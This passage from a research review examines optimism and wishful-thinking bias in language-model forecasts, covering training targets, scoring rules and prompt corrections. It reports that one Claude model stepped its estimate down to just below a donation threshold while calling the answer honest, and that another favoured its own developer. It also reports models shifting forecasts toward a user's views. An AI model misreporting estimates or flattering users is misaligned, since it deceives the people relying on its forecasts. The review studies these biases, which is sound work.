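Hu and Zhao applied that method to a single sentence in *Fin-Bias* (2026). They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each opening with a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The models read a report as published, without its opening sentence, or with a false rating in that sentence, then gave their own rating.

GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time when the sentence stating the rating was missing and 94.6% when it was present, so the sentence raised agreement by about 7 points. The 87.4% isn't evidence that the model copied the rating, because the analyst wrote the rest of the report to support the same rating, and a model that always said "bullish" would have agreed 72.3% of the time.

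When GPT-5 was given a false rating, its answer matched that rating 33.5% of the time. Without any rating, it disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases, so at most that share of its answers could have matched by coincidence. The false rating therefore changed at least 20.9% of its answers. Across all the models, the share of answers that matched the false rating ranged from 11% to 60% and averaged about 38%, with no clear link to model size.

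The experiment is much less informative about whether following the analysts did any harm. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and 0.3% bearish. Hu and Zhao ranked the shares by later returns and set their own proportions at 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. The comparison would therefore make analysts look too hopeful in any year when they expected most companies to do well, even if most did. Analysts and models were both right about 33% of the time, while answering "neutral" to everything would have scored 40%. Removing the analysts' rating barely changed GPT-5's accuracy, which went from 33.0% to 33.6%.

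Testing the model with a false rating can show whether ratings affect its forecast, but not why real analysts are positive. A positive rating would affect the forecast equally whether it reflected an analyst's hope, a sales pitch or sound judgment. Running the test separately for analysts whose employers do and don't seek the company's business would help connect the model's lean to a motive.

### When the user hopes for an answer

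*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a user's views affect a model's forecasts. It asked models for the probability of seven developments, including a crewed landing on Mars and a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease, both by 2040. Each question had three versions, one on its own, one with a line from a user in the field who believed the development would happen, and one with a line from a user in the field who doubted it. The researchers collected 100 answers to each version.

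The researchers measured each shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. A forecast that starts at 40% can rise by 60 points or fall by 40. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved 1–7% of the way toward a believer and 22–34% of the way toward a sceptic. From 40%, that is a rise of at most about 4 points or a fall of 9 to 14. DeepSeek moved about half of the possible distance in either direction. These shifts are larger than a typical question would produce, because the researchers had selected questions on which models moved both ways.

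The users in this test stated a belief and claimed expertise, so a model had some reason to shift its answer toward theirs. Attributing the same opinion to a third party, as *BASIL* does, would show how much of the shift depends on who holds the opinion. That control is also imperfect, because mentioning only one side's opinion may hint that the user shares it.

In another part of *CheatBench*, the user comes closer to stating a hope. The user says they may invest in a named AI company, that the investment will pay off only if the AI bubble doesn't burst soon, and asks how likely it is to burst within five years. Models gave lower estimates than they did without the investment. In an earlier round, Phan and colleagues had tried the opposite case, a short-seller who would profit from a crash, and every model lowered its estimate there too. Without that reversed version, a general response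 to talk of investments would have been mistaken for telling investors what they want to hear.

The investment question comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which kept the user's hope the same and changed the company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance of a crash when the user was considering Anthropic, which made the model, than when the user was considering OpenAI. Deference to the user can't explain the difference, because both users want the same outcome. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The tests were developed mainly on Claude models, so they may be better at finding Claude's biases than other models'.

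They also asked models for quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the reverse. Most models' estimates leaned toward the side that helped the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in steps to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold, while repeatedly describing the answer as honest in its summarized reasoning.

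This is a reversal test with no role-play, and the models failed it. But the estimate triggered the donation, so a model could do good by misreporting. That is more like a forecaster exaggerating to sway a vote than a fan believing the team will win. A test for wishful thinking would need to make the donation depend on the true number of spots, not on the model's answer.

Post-training also affects how far a user can move a forecast. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models with copies trained to sound warmer. The warm copies' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, 11 points higher when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed emotions. Training may therefore cause even a tilt that appears only when the user expresses a hope.

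### Comparing a base model with its assistant

If a tilt remains when the prompt contains only the question, it must be in the weights. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and an assistant built from it. Both models in a pair had the same pretraining, so a difference between them should come from post-training. The table gives Skew, the amount by which a model's probabilities of success and failure together exceed 100.

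| Model | Base | Assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
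| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's optimism. The changes are large, but Skew mostly measures a tendency to say yes. The table is good evidence that post-training changes how consistent a model's answers are, but it doesn't show whether the assistants are more hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama released all the responses, so anyone could settle this by calculating the chance of success that each model's two answers jointly imply.

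Five out of five is also weaker evidence of a regularity than it sounds. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five Qwen models would move in the same direction one time in 16, and all four Llama models one time in eight. Models from one developer also share much of their post-training, so they are far from independent. Cho and Koshiyama suggest, as a hypothesis, that Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more.

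Another problem is that base models often continue the text instead of answering in the requested format. Only 58–63% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were readable, and about 11% of those from Mistral's base model, compared with at least 91% for each of the others. The missing answers matter if they would have differed from the readable ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, with about 60% readable, the missing answers would need an average Skew of about +35 to erase the change, which seems unlikely. For Mistral, an average just below +5 would reverse the change, so that result is very weak evidence. Reading the probabilities a base model assigns to each possible number, instead of a complete answer, would avoid most of this problem.

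### A bias that appears only after fine-tuning

Pretraining may create a disposition that stays hidden until later training brings it out, so examining even a perfectly readable base model can mislead. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested for this by fine-tuning two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own and each other's instruction data (examples of requests with suitable answers). They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

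They then measured 32 biases, such as the tendency to be drawn toward an irrelevant number in the question. Each score compares a model's answers to a prompt that should provoke the bias with its answers to a neutral one. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that instruction data is not the main source of the biases. The researchers rated each way of grouping the models on a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means no real grouping. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014.

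Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in publicly available versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Pretraining clearly made more difference than fine-tuning, but the grouping was still weak (0.104), and their conclusion that biases come primarily from pretraining seems stronger than that result supports. The comparison also doesn't separate pretraining from other differences between OLMo and T5, such as size and design. The fine-tuning was lighter than what companies use and had no stage in which the model learns from ratings.

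Their most useful result for tracing a tilt concerns belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, both base models scored close to zero. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50, and most of the models fine-tuned on swapped data leaned the same way as the original fine-tuned version of their base model. Someone comparing only the base models with their assistants would have attributed the whole bias to post-training. The swap showed that the same instruction data could bring out opposite biases, depending on the base model.

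This may also reconcile the experiment with the results for Qwen and Llama. Post-training can change a score a lot while pretraining influences the direction of the change. Swapping Qwen's and Llama's post-training would show whether pretraining or post-training accounts for the opposite changes in Skew. The swap would need repeating with a desirability-reversal test, because a finding about the overall pattern of 32 biases doesn't establish where a lean toward good news comes from.

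### What political personas can and can't show

A model may have learned how hopeful people forecast without forecasting that way itself. Assigning it a persona helps to separate the two. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes a study in which Zarifhonarvar gave models personas with a political orientation and a social background, and asked what inflation they expected. The answers showed a partisan bias like the one in surveys of real people. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that left- and right-leaning personas also made models' support for political messages more polarized than under a neutral persona, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques.

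The models have therefore stored a link between people's loyalties and what they expect or endorse. By contrast, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* did not find human-like motivated reasoning in models without a persona. A stored pattern is harmless to a user if nothing in the conversation triggers it, but a passing remark about how the user votes might be enough to do so.

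A tester can locate a model's default by asking for the same forecast with no persona, as a Republican and as a Democrat. Suppose the model expects 2.6% growth as a Republican, 1.8% as a Democrat and 2.0% with no persona. Its default is then a quarter of the way from the Democratic forecast to the Republican one. If the default moves toward the higher forecast when the president changes, the model may have absorbed one side's hopes. If it stays near the lower one, a lasting difference in economic outlook is more likely. Personas can be caricatures, so it is better to compare the default with real survey answers from each party where they exist.

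Removing the pattern altogether could make forecasts less accurate. In Zarifhonarvar's study, accuracy fell when a generic forecaster replaced the personas. But the personas also included background and income, so partisanship itself may not have been what helped.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to find out whether models learn wishful thinking from human forecasts is to train them on forecasts from people with opposite wishes, which none of these studies did. Such an experiment would first create the wishes by assigning people sides at random, as Park and colleagues did when they assigned each student a team by coin toss. Several hundred people would read the same evidence about the same contests, write a short forecast with a probability, and win money if their assigned side won. The researchers would then train three copies of one base model: one on forecasts from people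 who wanted the first side to win, one on forecasts from people who wanted the second side to win, and one on forecasts from people with nothing at stake.

Half of the questions should be worded so that the wanted outcome is "no", because if it were always "yes", a copy could pick up a habit of saying yes. The later tests should distinguish what each copy learned. A higher forecast for the same team would show only that the copy had absorbed the opinion of that team's supporters. If it had learned the broader lesson that things tend to turn out as the writer hopes, the effect should also appear with new teams and new subjects. A general lean toward good news should appear in neutral questions about droughts or vaccines.

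Researchers could train further copies on the same forecasts with each writer's stake stated at the top. A model trained with this label may learn to associate the lean with that kind of writer, as it seems to have done with political personas, and keep the lean out of its default forecasts. Without the label, it can't distinguish a hopeful forecast from a well-informed one. To cover causes that resemble wishful thinking, researchers could add forecasts by people paid to persuade readers and by people who haven't heard an important piece of news.

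The main expense would be training runs. The experiment compares the copies' forecasts with each other, so it doesn't need outcomes, and if the differences between two copies have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 200 questions are enough to detect an average difference of 2 points. But two copies trained on identical data also differ by chance. If the average lean has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, three runs per group could reliably detect only a difference of about 4.6 points or more, and ten runs one of about 2.5 or more. The real difference may be small, since people on opposite sides often state probabilities less than 10 points apart, and a model might absorb only part of that gap.

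Fine-tuning existing models in this way would test how human forecasts affect a model when used as training targets. Testing their effect in pretraining would require training a new model on text that includes the forecasts. That would cost far more, though a small model might be enough to show whether the effect exists.

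## Choosing and correcting the training targets

A developer who trains a model to forecast has to choose a *target*, the answer that each training example rewards. Suppose an event has a true chance *q* of happening, and people's forecasts of it average *q* + *b*, where *b* is a shared bias. A model trained to match those forecasts learns *q* + *b*, and adding more of them doesn't remove the bias. It can learn *q* if it is trained on actual outcomes instead, with a score that rewards honest probabilities.

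### Why outcomes can teach the true chance

A *proper scoring rule* is a score on which forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they really believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The Brier score qualifies. For an event with chance *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

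The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Since a lower score is better, the best forecast is the true chance.

Other scores that look reasonable fail this test. If the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecast of *p* for an event with a 60% chance has an expected penalty of 0.6 − 0.2*p*. This is lowest at *p* = 1, so the model learns to answer 100%. A reward for picking the right side also fails, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same reward.

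### How many outcomes it takes to beat a biased forecast

A single outcome is a poor guide to a probability. The average of *n* independent outcomes has an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n*, while a human forecast with no random error and a bias of *b* always has an error of *b*². The two are equal when:

*n* = *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *b*²

For an even-chance event and a bias of 4 points, that is 0.25 ÷ 0.0016 = 156.25, so the outcomes are the better guide once there are at least 157 comparable cases. The table gives the break-even number for other biases.

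| Shared human bias | Event with a 50% chance | Event with a 10% or 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 9 |
| 4 points | 156 | 56 |
| 2 points | 625 | 225 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 900 |

Real human forecasts also scatter, but this barely changes the number of cases needed, because the scatter averages out along with the noise in the outcomes. A scatter of 10 points lowers the number from 156 to 150. Correlation between outcomes matters more. If the cases come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises from 156 to about 300.

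Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* uses simulations to reach a similar conclusion, that the market's forecast is the better target where the training data contain few similar events, and the outcome is better where they contain many. It also finds that a later market price is sometimes a better target than either the earlier price or the outcome. For example, traders in March know whether a rocket's February test succeeded, so the March price is closer to the outcome than the December price was, but less noisy than a plain yes or no. If hope still biases the traders in March, a model trained on that price will learn the bias.

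Human forecasts are therefore useful training targets for rare kinds of event, such as a change of government in a particular country, and where forecasters' wishes roughly balance. They are poor targets for product launches or quarterly earnings, which produce thousands of outcomes and whose forecasters mostly hope for the same thing. Between these cases, a blend of the human forecast and the average outcome does better than either alone. At the break-even point, weighting the two equally halves the expected squared error but leaves half the bias in the target.

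Deciding which cases are comparable in this calculation is difficult because it depends on what the model is learning. To learn how often governments fall, it needs cases about governments. But if its forecasts of welcome events are 4 points too high in every subject, it could learn that from elections, drug trials and football matches together.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* directly tests how much noisy outcomes impair learning. It uses school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treats each answer as a probability. One copy of a small model learned from the answers themselves. Another learned from simulated outcomes, so an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first copy got about 75% of the problems right and the second about 65%. A copy rewarded only for the format of its answers got 67.5%, so training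 on the noisy outcomes had typically done slight harm. In a separate experiment with real questions, models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything.

These results overstate the case against training on outcomes. According to a note added to the thesis in October 2026, its training method included a step, explained below, that weakens learning from outcomes. The thesis's main success was also measured by agreement with Polymarket prices, so a bias copied from the market would count as an improvement.

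### Learning from forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early compromise by keeping the crowd's forecast in the training target. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, they had two models write 16 forecasts, with reasoning, for each question and date, and kept only those that scored better than the crowd's. They then discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, because training on lucky extreme forecasts would have made the model overconfident. They averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to get the target. This left 13,253 of the 73,632 forecasts, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the latest 6,000.

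If the crowd gave an event a 60% chance and it happened, the averaging kept the targets between 60% and 67.5%, so the model could learn to move only slightly from the crowd's forecast.

This filter does not remove a bias that the model shares with the crowd. Suppose each event in a set has a 50% chance of happening and the crowd forecasts 54% for all of them. The targets are slightly above 54% for the half that happen and slightly below 54% for the half that don't. If the model's forecasts scatter evenly around the crowd's, these shifts cancel, and the average target is still 54%.

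A model that starts without the crowd's wishful bias picks up most of it through the filter. With forecasts scattered around 50% by 10 points, the average target is about 53%. The shift comes from the two safeguards against overconfidence, the 15-point limit and the averaging. Without the limit the average target would be 52%, and without either safeguard it would stay at 50%.

Fine-tuning improved the system's Brier score modestly, from 0.186 to 0.179. The crowd's score was 0.149.

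*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) replaced crowd forecasts as the training target by ranking a model's own forecasts by how close they came to the outcome. Two fine-tuned models scored 0.197 and 0.200 on 2,300 questions, about level with GPT-4o. They also beat copies trained with randomized labels, which is good evidence that they learned from the outcomes and not just from extra training.

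A ranking isn't a proper scoring rule, however, because it records which forecast was closer but not by how much. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, the higher of two forecasts wins 60% of the time, whether it is 65% or 95%, so ranking favours extreme answers. The fine-tuned models did make many more forecasts that were extremely accurate and slightly more that were badly wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on resolved questions

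In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer and becomes more likely to give answers like the well-rewarded ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score as the penalty. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They used each question once, in date order, because repeated exposure taught the model the answers. On 1,265 later questions, an average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, but the market did much better than all of them, at 0.151.

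A proper score isn't enough if the training algorithm then changes its scale. With a Brier penalty, an event that happens pushes the forecast up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and one that doesn't pushes it down in proportion to *p*. The average push is:

*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*

The forecast therefore stops moving when it reaches the true chance. But a popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model answer each question several times and normally divides the rewards by their standard deviation within that group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive how this changes the probability that the model learns. For yes-or-no questions on which the answers lie close together, their result implies that every push has about the same size, so the average push is proportional to:

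*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

The push on the forecast no longer depends on the forecast itself. For an event with an 80% chance, the push is always upward, so the forecast drifts toward 100%. For an event with an even chance, the push is zero, so a model that starts at 54% gets no correction. An inherited bias would therefore survive in close contests, where people's wishes have the most influence.

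In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem.

More recent projects leave out the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes training on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence and forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* used actual share returns through 2023 and tested the models from May 2025.

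| Training and test | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Thinking Machines, Metaculus | 38.6 | 45.8 | Slightly above the best general models tested |
| Share returns, 8-billion-parameter model | 24.0 | 47.0 | 52.4 (best general model tested) |

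The first three rows show Brier scores, where lower is better. Ye and colleagues' scores tend to be higher because they add up the errors on every possible answer. The last two rows use other scales, where higher is better. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 54.7 on the share task. Most of the general models in these comparisons are no longer among the best, but the gains from training are clear.

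On 265 questions, the model trained by Afifi and colleagues scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That difference is far too small to rule out luck. On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250.

These scores combine welcome and unwelcome outcomes, so they can't show whether training removed a lean toward good news. A 4-percentage-point lean adds only 0.0016 to the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, so a model's score could improve by ten times that amount while the lean stayed the same. The share model's higher score also doesn't establish that it stopped predicting too many gains.

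Ye and colleagues come closest to showing what changed. They gave the trained and untrained models identical articles, and the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Using articles it had found itself improved its score by only another 0.011 to 0.016. Even with no articles, it scored 0.035 better, so training had changed its default expectations. The change could include a smaller tilt, but it could equally be less overconfidence or a better sense of how often things happen. Forecasting each event on several dates also helped, with a Brier score of 0.626 against 0.668 for a single date. The extra dates give the model practice with different evidence, but they share one outcome, so they don't add to the 157 cases.

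Outcome training can also make some answers less coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions generated from daily news. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the project, training reduced most kinds of logical contradiction in forecasts for 2025 to 2028. But contradictions between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't rose by 46% on one measure and 37% on another. A tester should therefore ask about both success and failure again after training, since a model with better scores may give less consistent answers to the two questions.

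### Training on forecasts known to be right

Outcomes would be unnecessary if somebody could calculate the right forecast. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* does this for extrapolation from recent trends. Its authors generated series of numbers in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the one before, plus random noise:

next value = *ρ* × latest value + noise

Each value in the series is *ρ* times the previous one plus noise that averages zero, so the best forecast is exactly *ρ* times the latest value. If *ρ* is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20. Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on about 30,000 such examples, with only a small set of added weights trained, and then tested on new series.

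The test for overreaction was whether the model's forecasts turned out too high after it had raised them. Before fine-tuning, when *ρ* was zero, raising a forecast by 10 units was associated with an outcome 4.6 units lower relative to the forecast. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.7, which is not significantly different from zero, and the results for the other five values of *ρ* were similar. A warning about extrapolation in the prompt had only reduced the 4.6 to 4.4.

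The correction was narrower than these figures suggest. When *ρ* is zero, past values don't help predict future ones, so every forecast should be zero. The fine-tuned model's forecasts one step ahead were close to zero, but its forecasts two steps ahead averaged 6.0, up from 3.0 before training.

There is no formula for real shares, so the researchers used the next month's actual return as the target. They trained on data from 2001 to 2011 and tested on data from 2016 to 2024.

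| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Actual returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an extra 10 points of return last month | +3.9 points | −1.2 points | −0.5 points |
| Average monthly forecast or return | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning removed the extrapolation but overcorrected, so the model predicted larger reversals than occurred. It also made the forecasts far too optimistic. They averaged 2.9% a month, which compounds to about 41% a year, while actual returns averaged 1.1% a month, or 14% a year. The optimism may have arisen because the researchers used the model's single most likely answer, which can differ from the average of the returns it has learned to predict. The paper treats the exercise as a success because it measures only extrapolation, but anyone who corrects one bias should measure the others again.

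Motivated belief has no formula like *ρ* times the latest value for the correct forecast. Nobody can calculate the right probability that a party will win an election, so developers can't write it into a training example. The desirability-reversal test provides a partial benchmark, because the forecast should be the same whether the outcome is welcome or unwelcome. A developer could use the neutral version's forecast as the target for both the welcome and unwelcome versions. This would remove the difference between them, but if the neutral forecast were 10 points too high, all three forecasts would be 10 points too high.

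Simulated evidence could also provide a correct probability to train on. A program could generate river records from known flood probabilities, and the prompt could describe a flood as good or bad news. The prompt would not state the probability, so the model would have to estimate it from the records. This training might teach a model to ignore desirability in river records without changing how it reads a hopeful product announcement, so the model would still need testing on real news.

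### Repairing human forecasts

Where outcomes are too few, developers can try to improve the human forecasts before training on them.

**Weighting by track record.** The evidence for giving more weight to people with good past scores is discouraging. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus in which the combined forecast of all its users consistently beat that of the best 5, 10 or 30. The analysis compared dropping people with keeping them, so gentler weights might still help. Past accuracy is also the wrong measure of motivated belief, since football fans became more accurate over a season while still favouring their own team. Past signed error would be more relevant, but few people have made the 400 or so forecasts needed to tell a 5-point lean from chance. It may therefore be necessary to pool forecasters who have the same stake.

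When forecasters hope for opposing outcomes, giving each side equal weight can correct the average forecast. But a model trained on the individual texts may still learn two typical answers, such as 60% and 40%, and give one or the other. Training on the balanced average avoids this. Balancing can't help when everyone hopes for the same outcome.

**Preferring probabilities to outright predictions.** Wishful thinking biases outright predictions such as "X will win" much more than it biases stated probabilities, so dropping predictions without probabilities from the training targets should remove much of the bias. It would also remove most ordinary commentary, and the remaining text would come largely from forecasting sites, which cover only the subjects they choose.

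**Modelling the stake.** A developer who knows what each forecaster wanted can estimate the effect and subtract it:

forecast = *q* + *γ* × stake + random error

Here the stake is +1 for someone who wants the event and −1 for someone who dreads it, and *γ* is the size of the lean. When two people with opposite stakes forecast the same event, their forecasts differ by 2*γ* on average, because the unknown *q* cancels out. If individual forecasts scatter independently by 20 points, about 250 such pairs are enough to detect a 5-point difference. The estimate will be wrong if the two sides also have different information. Strategic forecasts need a separate term because they can lean the opposite way from wishful ones.

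In this evidence, selecting forecasters by track record is the only repair that has been compared with using the full crowd, and only for accuracy. Halawi and colleagues also dropped questions with few forecasts or little trading, and *Advancing Event Forecasting* suggests giving thinly traded markets less weight, but neither measured the effect on bias. The other repairs are inferred from psychological findings about people, and still need to be tested by training one model on the repaired forecasts and another on the originals.

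### What outcomes can't correct

A model trained with a proper scoring rule learns the frequency of "yes" among its training questions, which may differ from the frequency in the world. Suppose 200 questions ask whether something will happen within a year, and each has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the year. The year is over for 100 of them, and 30 of those resolved "yes". The year is half over for the other 100, so 15 have already resolved "yes" and 85 are still open. A developer who collects every resolved question gets 45 "yes" answers out of 115, or 39%, and the model learns to forecast 9 points too high. If most of the events are welcome, this error will look like wishful thinking.

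As in testing, the remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled closing date has passed, which Turtel and colleagues did for their test set. Generated questions carry a related risk, because news reports more often describe things that happened than things that didn't. *Curating the Future*, a later account of the work by Chandak and colleagues, reports that training on the generated questions made models worse until the researchers selected the questions carefully.

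The period the training questions cover also matters. Developers prefer events from after a model's training cutoff, so that it can't already know the answers, and that often leaves only a year or two. *Advancing Event Forecasting* gives the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and would be too optimistic in a recession, even though the outcomes it trained on were accurate. Many questions can also depend on a single event. Paleka and colleagues point out that if a benchmark's questions depend on who wins an election, a forecaster who bets everything on one candidate may score better than one who reports honest probabilities. Training on such questions would reward the same gamble. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that keeps training on a live stream of new questions, which would lengthen the period, but only as fast as events occur.

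Outcomes also have to be recorded correctly. If 5% of the events that didn't happen are recorded as "yes", a model will learn to forecast 52.5% for an event with an even chance. Such errors can come from disputes over wording, which would bias the forecasts upward if the people who settle them tend to favour the hopeful reading. They can also come from automated checking. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a model summarizing the news concluded that a market on whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire must have resolved "yes", while traders were pricing "yes" at 0.6%. Questions with clear rules avoid most disputes, but as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* observes of Polymarket, requiring a financial settlement filters out ambiguous questions altogether.

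Those ambiguous questions include many of the predictions in ordinary text, such as whether a technology will be good for schools or a company has a bright future. They never resolve, so a model gets no correction on them, even though they leave the most room for wishful thinking. *Advancing Event Forecasting* proposes using a model's own later judgment as the target, once more evidence is available. That could correct a prediction that later events clearly contradict, but if the model still favours good news when it makes the later judgment, the target will have the same bias.

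## Correcting forecasts from a finished model

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, give the model more to read, combine several answers, or adjust the final number. Each of these corrects some kinds of error, though it may leave a bias toward good news unchanged or even increase it.

### Warning the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the bias. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare this 3.5-point fall with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

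But a general lowering isn't a targeted correction. An optimist's answers are too high for success and too low for failure, so the first should fall and the second should rise. Suppose a model gives 60% for success and 50% for failure, and a warning moves its answers by four points:

| Effect of the warning | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | +10 | 55 |
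| Both answers fall | 56 | 46 | +2 | 55 |
| Only success falls | 56 | 50 | +6 | 53 |
| Success falls, failure rises | 56 | 54 | +10 | 51 |

Lowering both answers improves Skew the most but leaves optimism unchanged. Optimism falls the most with the change in the last row, which has no effect on Skew. Cho and Koshiyama report only one mean, so their result fits any of the three changes. It is also unclear which answers the mean covers, because GPT-5.4 averaged above 54 for both success and failure in an earlier run. The warning is meant for a model whose forecasts are too optimistic, and it could make overly pessimistic forecasts worse.

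Tests on real events are no more encouraging. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 questions that closed after the models' training data ended. Warnings about overconfidence and about anchoring (staying too close to an initial number) changed the Brier score by at most 0.001. Asking the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, which could be chance, and asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030. The models date from 2024, and these warnings weren't about optimism. Still, a user who adds a warning should check against actual outcomes whether it improves the forecasts, as with the instructions that only partly reduced extrapolation in stock forecasts.

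### Asking both ways and averaging

A user can ask for the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate conversations, then work out the chance of success that the two answers jointly imply:

(P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) ÷ 2

If the model answers 70% for success and 15% for failure, the corrected forecast is (70 + 85) ÷ 2 = 77.5% for success, which leaves 22.5% for failure. But if it answers 80% and 20%, the formula still gives 80% for success, even if that is too optimistic, because averaging cancels only a tendency to say yes or no.

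Imel and Qi (2026) show in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that if the sum of the two answers differs from 1 by *δ*, averaging lowers the mean Brier score over both wordings by *δ*² ÷ 4. For answers of 70% and 15%, *δ* is 0.15 and the score falls by 0.0056. Answers of 80% and 20% already add up to 1, so averaging doesn't change the score.

They also tried averaging on three small open models in a simulation where each round's answers became part of the next round's questions. By the last round, the averaged forecast scored better than the mean of the two wordings' scores for every model that could see the evidence, but it beat the better single wording for only one of them. Failing to beat the better wording matters little to a user who doesn't know which one that is. Someone who has tested both on past questions might do just as well with one, using half as many queries.

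Repeating the same question doesn't achieve the same thing. With Llama-3.2-3B, the sum of single answers to the two wordings differed from 1 by 0.184 on average, and averaging 80 answers to each wording only reduced this gap to 0.168. Reminding the model that the two outcomes are complementary had mixed effects, and made Qwen3-4B less consistent when it had no evidence to read.

Some models' probabilities have little inconsistency for averaging to correct. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked models for the probability that a label applied to a text and the probability that it did not, which should sum to 1. The sum was off by an average of 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. By Imel and Qi's formula, averaging should improve their Brier scores by at least 0.0037 and 0.0010, respectively. The paper also cites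 a study in which GPT-5's answers were almost perfectly complementary, so averaging them would change almost nothing.

### Recalibrating from past errors

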